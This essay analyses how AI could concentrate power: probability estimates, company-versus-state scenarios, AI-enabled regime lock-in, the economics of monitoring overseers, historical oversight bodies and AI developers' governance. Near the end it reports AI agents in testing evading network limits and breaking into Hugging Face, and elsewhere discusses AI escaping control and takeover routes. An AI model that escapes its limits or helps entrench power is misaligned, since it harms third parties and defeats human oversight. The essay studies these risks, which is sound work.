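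Citizens could vote to tax AI companies and live comfortably on the proceeds, much as Norwegians live partly on oil. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI to one funded by oil, and many oil states treat their citizens badly because they don't depend on them for tax revenue. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive this sort of wealth. But Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs its citizens for nearly everything else, including its army and civil service.

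Hadshar takes the gradual version seriously too. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, she described a future in which a handful of people shape the information others receive and end up controlling the political decisions that matter. Elections might still take place, and the votes might be counted honestly. Kulveit and colleagues go further. In their account, nobody may be in control at all, with companies and agencies competing through systems that no human fully directs.

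A coup happens at a particular time and is carried out by particular people, so a soldier or a judge can recognise it and refuse to take part. When a population loses influence gradually, there is no such moment to refuse. Transparency would also do less to prevent this gradual loss than to prevent a coup, because the loss doesn't depend on secrecy and everyone could watch it happen in the employment figures. But a coup would be much easier once the population had lost its place in the economy and the army, because θ would already be high.

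*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* covers both cases with one definition. The definition applies when AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people and the result becomes structurally entrenched, regardless of how they gained that power.

### How likely it is

The most specific recent estimate is in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay for Forethought's newsletter that appeared on LessWrong on 26 November. It gives a probability of about 23% that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control of the future. The estimate is conditional on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arriving before 2100, and on developers solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems can be trusted to carry out their controllers' wishes.

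Suppose a reader thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving this century and that, if it does, developers have a 50% chance of solving alignment. The 23% estimate applies only if both happen, which has a 30% probability, so this route to disaster adds about 7 percentage points (0.3 × 23%) to her overall estimate. If alignment fails, the AI systems may take control themselves, which is a separate risk.

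The 23% is a judgement. The author says that the numbers mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The ranges are wide. There is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency, so a careful person could easily arrive at 5% or 50%. The breakdown is more useful than the total because it depends on comparing the routes with each other.

Most of this risk involves presidents, prime ministers and dictators. In nonplus's view, the most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of democracies in AI or an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Company leaders account for only about 8% of it, mainly because their own government would probably notice a company's growing power and could step in.

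If this is right, it complicates the usual remedy for the risk of an AI company seizing power, which is closer government supervision. Supervision should reduce the risk from the company, but it also gives a president many opportunities to make a deal with the company, one of the two routes that worry nonplus most. Government officials who learn the company's secrets could also use them.

Other surveys can't confirm the figure because they cover different questions. MIT researchers asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that centralisation of power was one of five that stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 even with cost-effective precautions. However, the study counted more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which is far less extreme than 25 people owning the future.

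It is also unclear how much time there is. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, someone will build superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano worries mainly about AI systems that escape everyone's control, but a system able to overthrow a government for itself could presumably do so for a person who controlled it. His forecast is another judgement, and it is more alarming than most of his colleagues' would be.

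### Whether a government could stop a company

Today a government would easily win a fight with an AI company. It can arrest the executives, cut off the electricity or send soldiers to the data centres. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns even 1% of the world's income, and none has an army. A data centre big enough to train the best models is also hard to hide. Anyone who thinks a company could overpower a state has to explain which of these facts would change.

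Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that the leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. This is less reassuring if AI enormously speeds up AI research, because a company could then make a great deal of progress in a few months.

The faster AI improves, the larger the advantage a company gets from being a few months ahead. In a simple model, the amount of useful work a company's AI can do doubles every d months, and a rival is L months behind, so the leader's AI can do 2^(L/d) times as much work as the rival's. With a lead of three months and a doubling time of a year, that factor is about 1.2, which hardly matters. If the doubling time falls to a month, the factor is 8. If it falls to a week, the three months contain thirteen doublings, and the factor is about 8,000.

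Cotra thinks that in the extreme case neither human institutions nor any rival's AI could defend against the leading company's AI. The police and the army would have to rely on that company for protection, including against the company itself. If its AI obeyed the chief executive ahead of the ordinary chain of command, she writes, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the whole government. The company could instead keep its best systems for itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

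The second version seems harder to carry out. Designing a weapon is mostly thinking, but building thousands takes factories, metal and time, and neighbours would notice. A company that kept its AI internal might do better with cyberattacks and persuasion, which need only computers. In the first version, the company wouldn't need to build weapons, because the government would have bought its systems and installed them in the government's own weapons.

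Cotra acknowledges that this scenario depends on how fast AI research would accelerate. Weekly doublings may be impossible, since researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and for new chips to arrive. The model also assumes that the rival stays exactly three months behind. A rival that stole the leader's system would catch up immediately, and Christiano expects that China would steal the weights of a superintelligence if the laboratories kept racing without better security. Poor security would therefore limit a company's exclusive access, but it would also give the system to another small group that controls an army.

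Governments also have to notice the danger in time. They can count data centres, but a building full of chips looks the same whether the system inside is ordinary or ten years ahead. A government that relied on the company's account would learn of the danger only when the company chose to disclose it. One of Cotra's readers, commenting as Linch, thinks a partial or full government takeover of AI companies is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. After such a takeover, the executive branch would decide whom the systems obey and who may use them, which would fit nonplus's view that heads of government are the main danger.

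Cotra suggests two rules. Companies should have to sell outsiders any model they use internally, and they should train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone to secretly train them otherwise. The first rule addresses exclusive access, but it would be very hard to apply to the models in the Axios story, because a company that couldn't safely release a model would have to stop using it. Some people would consider that an advantage. Supervised access for government agencies and outside researchers might achieve much of the same effect with less risk.

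Her second rule addresses both kinds of loyalty, and would prevent the crudest coups. But a ruler with a compliant legislature can change the law. Many leaders have legally extended their own terms, and an AI system that obeyed the law would help carry out the new one. Someone outside the company also needs to check that it follows both rules, which is difficult to arrange when the company's work is secret.

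### How long it could last

Past dictators have all relied on subordinates with ambitions of their own. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He reports that insiders overthrew 205 of them (68%) in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy removed 30, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

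The people best placed to remove a dictator are the ones he employs. If AI systems loyal to him took over their jobs, most of the threat would disappear. Suppose a ruler has a 5% chance of being removed each year, with the causes in the same proportions as in Svolik's figures. If AI eliminated coups, uprisings and assassinations, only the causes behind 46 of the 303 cases would remain, and his yearly risk would fall to about 0.8%.

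The half-life of a regime is the time by which it has an even chance of having fallen. If the chance of removal each year is a constant p, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − p)^t. Setting this equal to one half gives

t = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − p))

If a regime has a 5% chance of falling each year, its half-life is about 13.5 years. At 0.8% the half-life is about 86 years, and at 0.1% it is about 693 years. The chance of lasting a century is less than 1% at a yearly risk of 5% and about 90% at a yearly risk of 0.1%.

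Nobody knows how likely an AI-backed regime would be to collapse in a given year. This uncertainty is not very reassuring, because even if most such regimes were fragile, those still in power a century later could mostly be the durable exceptions. Suppose nine out of ten had a 5% yearly risk of collapse and one in ten had a 0.1% risk. After a century, about 10% of all the regimes would still exist, and about 94% of those survivors would be the durable kind.

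Natural death is a separate problem for a ruler. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that succession has been the great weakness of totalitarian states. Stalin and Mao kept their systems intact while they lived, but the men who eventually followed them believed less and relaxed the terror. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that of 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, 92% were outlived by their regimes. These findings are compatible because the Soviet and Chinese Communist parties both kept power after their leaders died but changed how they ruled. A secretive group that wanted only to stay in office might not mind such changes, but one with a fixed plan for humanity would.

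AI could remove this weakness as well. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a ruler could leave his goals to AI systems that never die or abandon those goals. A human successor may forget or quietly reject the founder's aims, but digital information can be copied exactly, and the copies can be compared to find errors. Suppose a regime stores each instruction in three places, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming corrupted in a year. If the regime follows the version that most copies agree on and repairs any copy that differs, the chance of an error in that year is about three in a million, and more copies would reduce it further.

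"AGI and Lock-in" concludes that an institution run by AI systems could probably pursue almost any set of goals competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This assumes that the world's main economic and military powers set up the institution, or at least that it can defend itself against any attacker. It also assumes that the AI systems have the goals their makers intended. Keeping many copies of a system protects against accidents, but if the system is badly designed, every copy will have the same flaw and a majority vote among them won't correct it.

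The founders could also turn on each other before they finished. If two dozen people each had some control over the AI systems, they would have good reason to fear each other, and whoever acted first might take full control. This could lead to a single dictator or a war. It could also push them to sign a written agreement that their AI systems would enforce against all of them. That arrangement would also be stable, though presumably no better for everyone outside the group.

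Rulers have usually become worse informed as people grew more afraid of them. Loyal AI systems might fix this, since they have no careers to protect. But if a ruler trained them by rewarding the answers he liked, they would become very good at telling him what he wanted to hear. Ceaușescu, for example, would probably have rewarded a model for predicting that the crowd would cheer at his last rally, where it booed him.

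Caplan's main fear is a world with only one government. Other countries can invade a totalitarian regime, shelter its exiles, or show its people that life could be better. He guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and then lasting at least a thousand more. He lowered his guess to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if it fell to one. He wrote this before AI chatbots were a concern, but he still seems right that the risk is higher with fewer independent countries. A regime whose AI had removed every internal threat would still face threats from its neighbours, unless its AI had dealt with those as well.

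## Overseers who are let into the secret

A regime that had secured itself with AI would be very hard to remove, so outsiders have to learn what a secretive institution is doing while they can still stop it. But if its secrets really are dangerous, it can't publish them. The usual compromise is closed oversight, in which a few outsiders may see the secrets but not publish them. Dath ilan's Meta-Keepers and the intelligence committees of the US Congress both work this way. Closed oversight is better than trusting the institution only if the overseers investigate properly and report honestly.

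### Who guards the guardians

In a satire about husbands who lock up their wives, the Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the question when he accepted a Nobel prize. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) contrasts Juvenal with Plato, who thought it absurd that the rulers of a good city should need watching.

Unless we share Plato's confidence, every overseer needs another overseer, and the chain never ends. Hurwicz proposed closing the chain into a circle, in which an auditor watches an agency, a committee checks that the auditor does so properly, and the agency checks that the committee does its job. But all three may prefer to avoid conflict. The agency can ignore the committee's laziness as long as the committee ignores the auditor's and the auditor ignores the agency's crimes.

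Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, is more pessimistic about guardians who have no ethical motives and can make corrupt deals with their neighbours in the chain. For example, a third guardian who catches the second hiding a breach could have him fined $50,000. If he offers her $30,000 to forget it, both are better off, so the fine deters him less than it should. Strulovici answers Juvenal with "no one", because he finds that monitoring is impossible in such a chain unless rewards or punishments are unlimited.

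Hurwicz's theory includes "interveners" who act altruistically instead of in their own interest, according to his son's summary, quoted in MPR News' *Leonid Hurwicz explained* (2007). Even one guardian who can't be bribed gives everyone below her a reason to behave. But nobody can reliably identify such people, so it also matters how much temptation the other guardians face.

### What an honest overseer costs

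The French economist Jean Tirole studied what happens when a supervisor and the person he supervises collude against their employer. His working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), which a journal published the following year, argues that such collusion can greatly reduce how much supervisors do and how much information they pass on. We can use a simple version of the idea to calculate what it costs to keep an overseer honest.

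Let G be the value to an institution of hiding a breach, so that it would pay up to G to keep the overseer quiet. Bribes lose some of their value on the way, because the parties have to disguise them as consulting fees or a job in three years' time. If a share k is lost, the overseer receives at most (1 − k)G. An overseer who cares only about money will therefore stay honest only if a truthful report pays him w, where

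w ≥ (1 − k)G

If G is 100 and k is 0.3, the overseer's reward for reporting must be at least 70. The public can lower that reward by making bribes harder to pass. For example, banning overseers from taking jobs with the institution might raise k to 0.6, which would reduce the minimum reward to 40.

An ordinary salary doesn't count towards w, because the overseer collects it whether he reports the breach or not. It helps deter him from taking a bribe only if he would lose it when caught. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, he must stand to lose 700 for the expected loss to match a bribe of 70.

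Paying for reports can also lead to extortion, because an overseer who earns 70 for every breach reported can threaten to invent one. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) find that a well-designed organisation may tolerate some bribery but never extortion, which penalises people who have behaved well. They recommend making information "hard", so that overseers have to prove what they report. This is difficult in a secret programme, where very few people can examine the proof.

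No reward is large enough when G is control of a state, because a parliament can't offer an inspector 70% of everything a country's rulers could take. Any reward it did offer would come from a budget that the plotters expected to control soon, so they could always promise more. The inspector might doubt their promise, since they would have little use for him once they had won. But they could reassure him by making him a full member of the group, and he might agree with its aims anyway.

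Having several independent overseers helps a good deal. Let n overseers each be able to expose the breach, and let only the first to report it receive w. The institution must now match that reward for every one of them, at a total cost of nw/(1 − k). Bribery stops being worthwhile when this exceeds G, or

w > (1 − k)G/n

With five overseers, the necessary reward falls from 70 to just over 14, and the public pays it only once. Montesinos faced the same problem with Peru's television channels. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who would intervene. If one overseer in ten would refuse any bribe, the chance of at least one refusing is 41% among five and 88% among twenty.

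These figures assume that the overseers are independent. Twenty people chosen by one president from one profession may share his loyalties or have the same blind spots. Adding overseers also raises the chance that someone will reveal a dangerous secret. The unilateralist's formula gives an 18% chance that at least one of twenty people will reveal it if each has a 1% chance of doing so.

### Testing the monitor

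An overseer may fail to check for breaches even if nobody has bribed them. If breaches are rare, an overseer who never checks and always reports that all is well will nearly always be right. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract to deal with this, in which the people in charge sometimes secretly arrange a breach and pay the overseer for reporting it.

If a proper inspection takes effort worth c to the overseer and a share q of inspections contain an arranged breach, the reward for finding one must be at least c/q. For example, if the effort is worth 5 and one inspection in twenty is a test, the reward must be at least 100. Doubling the share of tests would halve this minimum. There must also be a penalty for baseless reports, or the overseer could report a breach every time without inspecting.

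He can't tell an arranged breach from a real one, so he has to look for both. He also has to worry that any breach he is bribed to ignore might be a test.

Such a test exposed failures in US airport screening in 2015. Undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to results leaked to the press. Years without a hijacking had not revealed how much the screeners were missing.

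However, staging a breach usually requires help from someone inside the institution, and that person can warn the overseer. An institution that wants an inattentive overseer will make sure he hears about every test. The tester therefore needs to be someone the institution doesn't control, but who knows its work well enough to invent a convincing breach. Letting another outsider into the secret brings back part of the regress, though a tester needs much less access than a permanent overseer.

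### Patrols and complaints

Most government oversight avoids these difficulties because the public monitors the agencies. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes "police patrols" from "fire alarms". In a patrol, legislators or their staff check a sample of an agency's work for trouble. With fire alarms, they give citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and investigate when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms because they take less of its time. A legislature that seems to neglect oversight may therefore just be relying on complaints.

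This works for a housing agency because a tenant notices when she loses her benefits, but someone whose letters the CIA opens doesn't notice. Even people who suspect surveillance may not get a hearing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law, and the Supreme Court dismissed their case 5–4 because they couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. The government keeps that information secret. Employees know what is going on, but if only six people have heard of a programme, their superiors can easily guess who complained.

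The overseers of a secretive institution have to look for abuses themselves. If an agency runs 200 secret programmes and a committee's staff can examine 20 of them at random each year, the staff have a 10% chance of finding any particular bad one in a year and a 41% chance over five years. But the agency supplies the list of programmes, and random checks will never find one that it leaves out.

### The Council of Ten

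Venice had a secretive security council for nearly five centuries without becoming a dictatorship. Its nobles created the Council of Ten as a temporary body in 1310, after a failed coup, but it lasted until Napoleon ended the republic in 1797. The Council ran spies, tried nobles in secret and collected denunciations that people posted through stone lions' mouths.

The nobles took care that no one could use the Council of Ten to seize power. The Great Council, the assembly of adult noblemen, elected the Ten for a single year. Nobody could serve two years in a row, or at the same time as a close relative. Three heads led the Ten for a month at a time, during which they had to avoid the city's social life, where someone might lobby or bribe them. The doge, Venice's elected head of state, and his six councillors also sat with the Ten.

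These rules seem to have worked. No member ever turned the Council into a personal dictatorship, and in 1355 it beheaded a doge, Marino Faliero, who had plotted to make himself a prince. Venice's other institutions and its jealous noble families also helped prevent dictatorship, so we can't say how much the rules achieved alone.

The rules limited the members much better than they limited the Council of Ten. By the sixteenth century the Ten had taken over a large part of foreign policy and finance, with the help of extra nobles who joined their meetings. In 1582 the Great Council refused to elect those extra members, and the Senate recovered much of the business it had lost. In 1628 a nobleman, Renier Zeno, accused the doge's family of breaking the law and the Ten of protecting the powerful. The Ten banished him. The Great Council overturned the sentence and appointed correctors to revise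 the Ten's powers, but the Ten kept most of their criminal jurisdiction.

Rotation also did little to prevent mistakes in secret trials. In 1622 the Ten executed Antonio Foscarini, a former ambassador to England, on a charge of passing secrets to foreign agents. Within a year they discovered that the witnesses had lied, and they publicly cleared his name. Few secretive bodies have been as honest about a fatal error, but an open trial might have exposed the witnesses before his execution.

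The reformers succeeded because the Great Council controlled who sat on the Ten. The Great Council could withhold its votes without knowing the Ten's secrets, but it did have to notice that something was wrong. It could notice because the Ten's takeover of foreign policy affected many other noblemen who were used to running it.

### What the Church Committee found

American intelligence agencies grew for nearly thirty years after the Second World War with very little supervision from Congress. A few senior legislators received private briefings and seldom asked for more. In 1956 one of them, Senator Leverett Saltonstall, said the difficulty was the legislators' own reluctance to learn certain things, not the CIA's reluctance to talk.

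In 1975, after newspapers reported that the CIA had spied on Americans, the Senate set up a select committee chaired by Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. Its reports described CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro. They showed that the agency had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters in the United States over twenty years. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies. The FBI had at one point listed at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. It had also tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation and sent him an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion that he kill himself.

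The FBI had also investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years to see whether communists controlled it. In the first year, FBI agents reported that the organisation tended to avoid communists. An outside overseer with access to the file could have asked in the second year why the investigation was continuing.

These findings are some of the best evidence that secrecy protects ordinary abuse as well as real secrets, because the committee worked from the agencies' own records and interviewed their officials. It had about 150 staff and the power to issue subpoenas, and it published most of what it found. It also had unusual political support because Watergate had just forced a president to resign, and a committee with the same powers might have achieved much less in 1965.

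Church worried about entrenchment as well as past abuses. He warned on television in August 1975 that if a dictator ever took charge in America, the NSA's technology could let him impose total tyranny, and there would be no way to fight back.

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Their members see far more than Saltonstall did, but the executive branch can still decide how useful a briefing will be. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, learned that the NSA was monitoring some Americans' international communications without warrants. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he felt unable to evaluate the programme because he couldn't consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, which later proved that he had objected, but his objection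 didn't change the programme.

A member who does understand a secret may be unable to use it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He couldn't tell them that the government was collecting records of nearly all their phone calls. The Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say in the chamber, but Wyden would probably have lost his seat on the intelligence committee, and with it his access to classified information.

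The committees have done best when they had their own staff and direct access to documents. From 2009, Senate investigators studied the CIA's use of torture by reading more than six million pages of its records. They concluded that the CIA had misled Congress and the White House about how well the torture worked. During the inquiry, CIA employees searched computers that the Senate staff were using. The CIA's director first denied this, then apologised after the agency's inspector general confirmed it.

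### A court that hears one side

Congress also created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978. The government must ask it for permission before wiretapping suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States. The Chief Justice chooses its members from sitting federal judges, who serve for up to seven years and can't be reappointed. The court normally hears only from the government, because telling the suspect would ruin the surveillance.

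Between 1979 and 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved more than 33,900 applications and refused about a dozen, or roughly 0.03%. Critics called it a rubber stamp. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, replied in 2013 that the figures covered only final applications. Government lawyers often changed or withdrew a request after hearing that a judge was likely to refuse it. He had the court's staff keep count for three months that summer, and 24.4% of applications changed substantially during review.

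Later figures support him. The federal courts' administrative office reported that in 2018 the court received 1,318 applications, modified 261, denied 42 in part and denied 30 outright. About a quarter therefore did not go through as the government had proposed. The judges evidently read the applications and object to some.

But they can't easily tell whether the facts in an application are true. In 2011 another presiding judge, John Bates, complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme. The court learned of these errors because the government admitted them.

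In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, examined four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. He found 17 significant errors and omissions, including evidence in Page's favour that the FBI had left out. The four judges who approved the applications had missed these problems because they saw only what the government submitted, while Horowitz could open the FBI's files and question its agents. His office then sampled 29 other applications and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all 25 for which the FBI could produce its supporting files. The department judged nearly all of these errors minor.

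### The watchdogs dismissed in 2025

Inspectors general such as Horowitz work inside government departments and look for waste, fraud and misconduct. On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed 17 of them. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reports that the 17 included all but two of the cabinet departments' inspectors general. Each received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities".

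The Inspector General Act (IGA) required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before removing an inspector general. Congress had added the requirement for detailed reasons in 2022, after Trump removed two inspectors general in 2020, saying he had lost confidence in them (The Washington Times, 2025). Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote, "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious," but she refused to reinstate them. If she had, Trump could have given notice and removed them again a month later, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*.

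Congress had therefore given the inspectors general little more than a delay, and even that failed because Trump ignored the rule and the court wouldn't restore the lost 30 days. The officials may still win money. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records that Reyes paused the case pending a Supreme Court ruling. In July 2026 she told both sides to start working towards motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial.

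The five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was more closely involved with secret programmes. It reviews the government's counterterrorism work, including classified surveillance. In 2014 it concluded that the bulk collection of phone records lacked a sound legal basis, although surveillance court judges had repeatedly approved it. In January 2025 the White House told the board's Democratic members to resign and dismissed them when they refused. Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* notes that this left one Republican, too few for the board to conduct its normal business.

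Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, alleging that the sole purpose of the dismissals was to deprive the board of a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated civil liberties. In May 2025 Walton, the judge who had defended the surveillance court's record in 2013, ordered the government to restore both men, but an appeals court suspended his order in July (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). The appeals judges thought the government would probably win, since Congress had never clearly said that the president needed a reason to remove a member. They added that forcing a president to work with officials he has removed interferes with his power to supervise the executive branch.

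Clear wording might not have saved them either. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* describes the ruling as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, while CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* more cautiously describes it as covering "certain independent boards and commissions".

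That difference matters to an overseer whose job is to investigate and advise. At the end of October, Judge Dabney Friedrich applied *Slaughter* to the National Transportation Safety Board. By law, the president could remove the board's members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. According to RedState's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026), she agreed that Trump had broken that law but held that it couldn't override the Constitution. She counted both investigating accidents and issuing binding regulations as executive functions of the board. If other courts also treat investigation as an executive function, a president will be able to dismiss almost any watchdog within the executive branch.

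The privacy board's case reached a panel of appeals judges in November. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, reports that the members' lawyer argued Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent by moving it out of the president's own office and deleting a crucial clause from its founding law. But Felten can't return even if the judges agree. His term formally ended in January 2025, and Walton's order would have let him stay for at most one more year. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, so further appeals could use up much of what is left.

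The president has a serious argument for being able to remove inspectors general. He answers to voters, and a watchdog he can't remove answers to hardly anyone. Somebody has to be able to dismiss an inspector general who is lazy, partisan or corrupt, so Juvenal's question about who guards the guards applies here too. But a president who can dismiss her at will can also dismiss her for doing her job well, and if her findings are secret, voters may not be able to tell why he did it.

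### Overseers that a president cannot dismiss

Most of the overseers that kept their independence in 2025 were outside the executive branch. Trump could not dismiss the members of the intelligence committees, because voters elect them and Congress assigns their committee seats. He also could not dismiss the surveillance court's judges, whom the Chief Justice picks from among federal judges with life tenure. The Government Accountability Office audits federal spending for Congress. The president appoints its head to a fifteen-year term from a list that congressional leaders suggest, but only Congress can remove him.

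This protection limits what the overseer may do. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that because Congress can remove the head of the accountability office, he can't exercise executive power. He can investigate and report, but someone else has to cut the budget or prosecute. Bovens's account of accountability allows one body to judge and another to impose the consequences, so the arrangement fails only if the second body does nothing.

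Protection from dismissal does little for an overseer who can't investigate. Rockefeller had a secure seat but no staff to help him understand what he had heard, and the judges who approved the Page applications had life tenure but no investigators. The Church Committee had staff and subpoenas, and Horowitz had staff with access to the FBI's files. But the staff of a watchdog inside the executive branch are federal employees, and they may lose their own protection from dismissal. CBS News reports that a federal appeals court is considering whether the president may dismiss two immigration judges without following the civil service laws. Their lawyer says the government's argument could let the president fire every civil servant at will. If that argument succeeds, a president could leave an inspector general in her post but fire her staff.

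An overseer with all these protections can still choose not to look. Saltonstall didn't ask the CIA harder questions, even though nobody could have dismissed him for it. A committee whose majority belongs to the president's party also has a reason to avoid finding anything, and the minority usually can't issue subpoenas without the majority's consent. Giving the minority some subpoena power would let it open an inquiry on its own. Some of these inquiries would be partisan nuisances, but a secretive institution would have to satisfy both parties to avoid scrutiny.

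## Who can check an AI developer

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction. The agents got past the limits on their network access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An overseer who saw only finished products could not have noticed the problem.

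Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the people who can build AI systems, those who can check them and those who have the authority to stop them are not the same people. They also argue that a power to stop a system is only a claim until somebody has used or tested that power.

### Boards and trusts

OpenAI began as a charity, and the charity's board controlled the company that made ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

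OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they had little information and few allies. One director, Helen Toner, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Many employees expected to make money from a coming share sale, which the dismissal put in doubt. The board also refused to explain its decision in any detail, so it was asking staff to trust directors they hardly knew over a chief executive they liked. A law firm later reviewed the affair and blamed a breakdown of trust, not a dispute over product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders still can't judge who was right.

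The employees won because OpenAI could not operate without them. If AI systems did most of the company's work, a threat to resign would matter much less. A board could then dismiss a chief executive more easily, provided the systems obeyed the board. If the systems obeyed the chief executive, neither the board nor the staff would have much power over him.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the new company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Nearly all the other directors sat on both, so for the Foundation to overrule the company's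 board, they would have to reverse decisions they had made as company directors. The committee's power over releases also does little about a model that the company uses only internally. And when OpenAI postpones a model, outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee ordered the delay or management chose it.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who own no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. A majority of directors can replace the chief executive, so the trustees have real power, but they depend on the company for most of what they know. According to Anthropic's own description of the trust, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also been preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation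 above $2 trillion. Directors who stopped the company's most important project would face many angry investors, and OpenAI's board gave in when far less money was at stake.

At Meta and xAI, the founder controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta shares carry ten votes each and give him a majority of the votes, so he can replace any director who opposes him. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI, which he merged into his rocket company SpaceX in early 2026. Neither man has to worry about being fired by his board, as Altman was at OpenAI. Their directors can advise them, and shareholders can sue if they break the law.

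### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a test of the model alone can't reveal.

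On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Outside assessors who work inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems and records are called embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says this oversight is kept closed because some of the relevant information would help malicious people or competitors.

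Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This is much better than METR's arrangement earlier in the year, when the companies taking part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had to approve any non-public information it disclosed.

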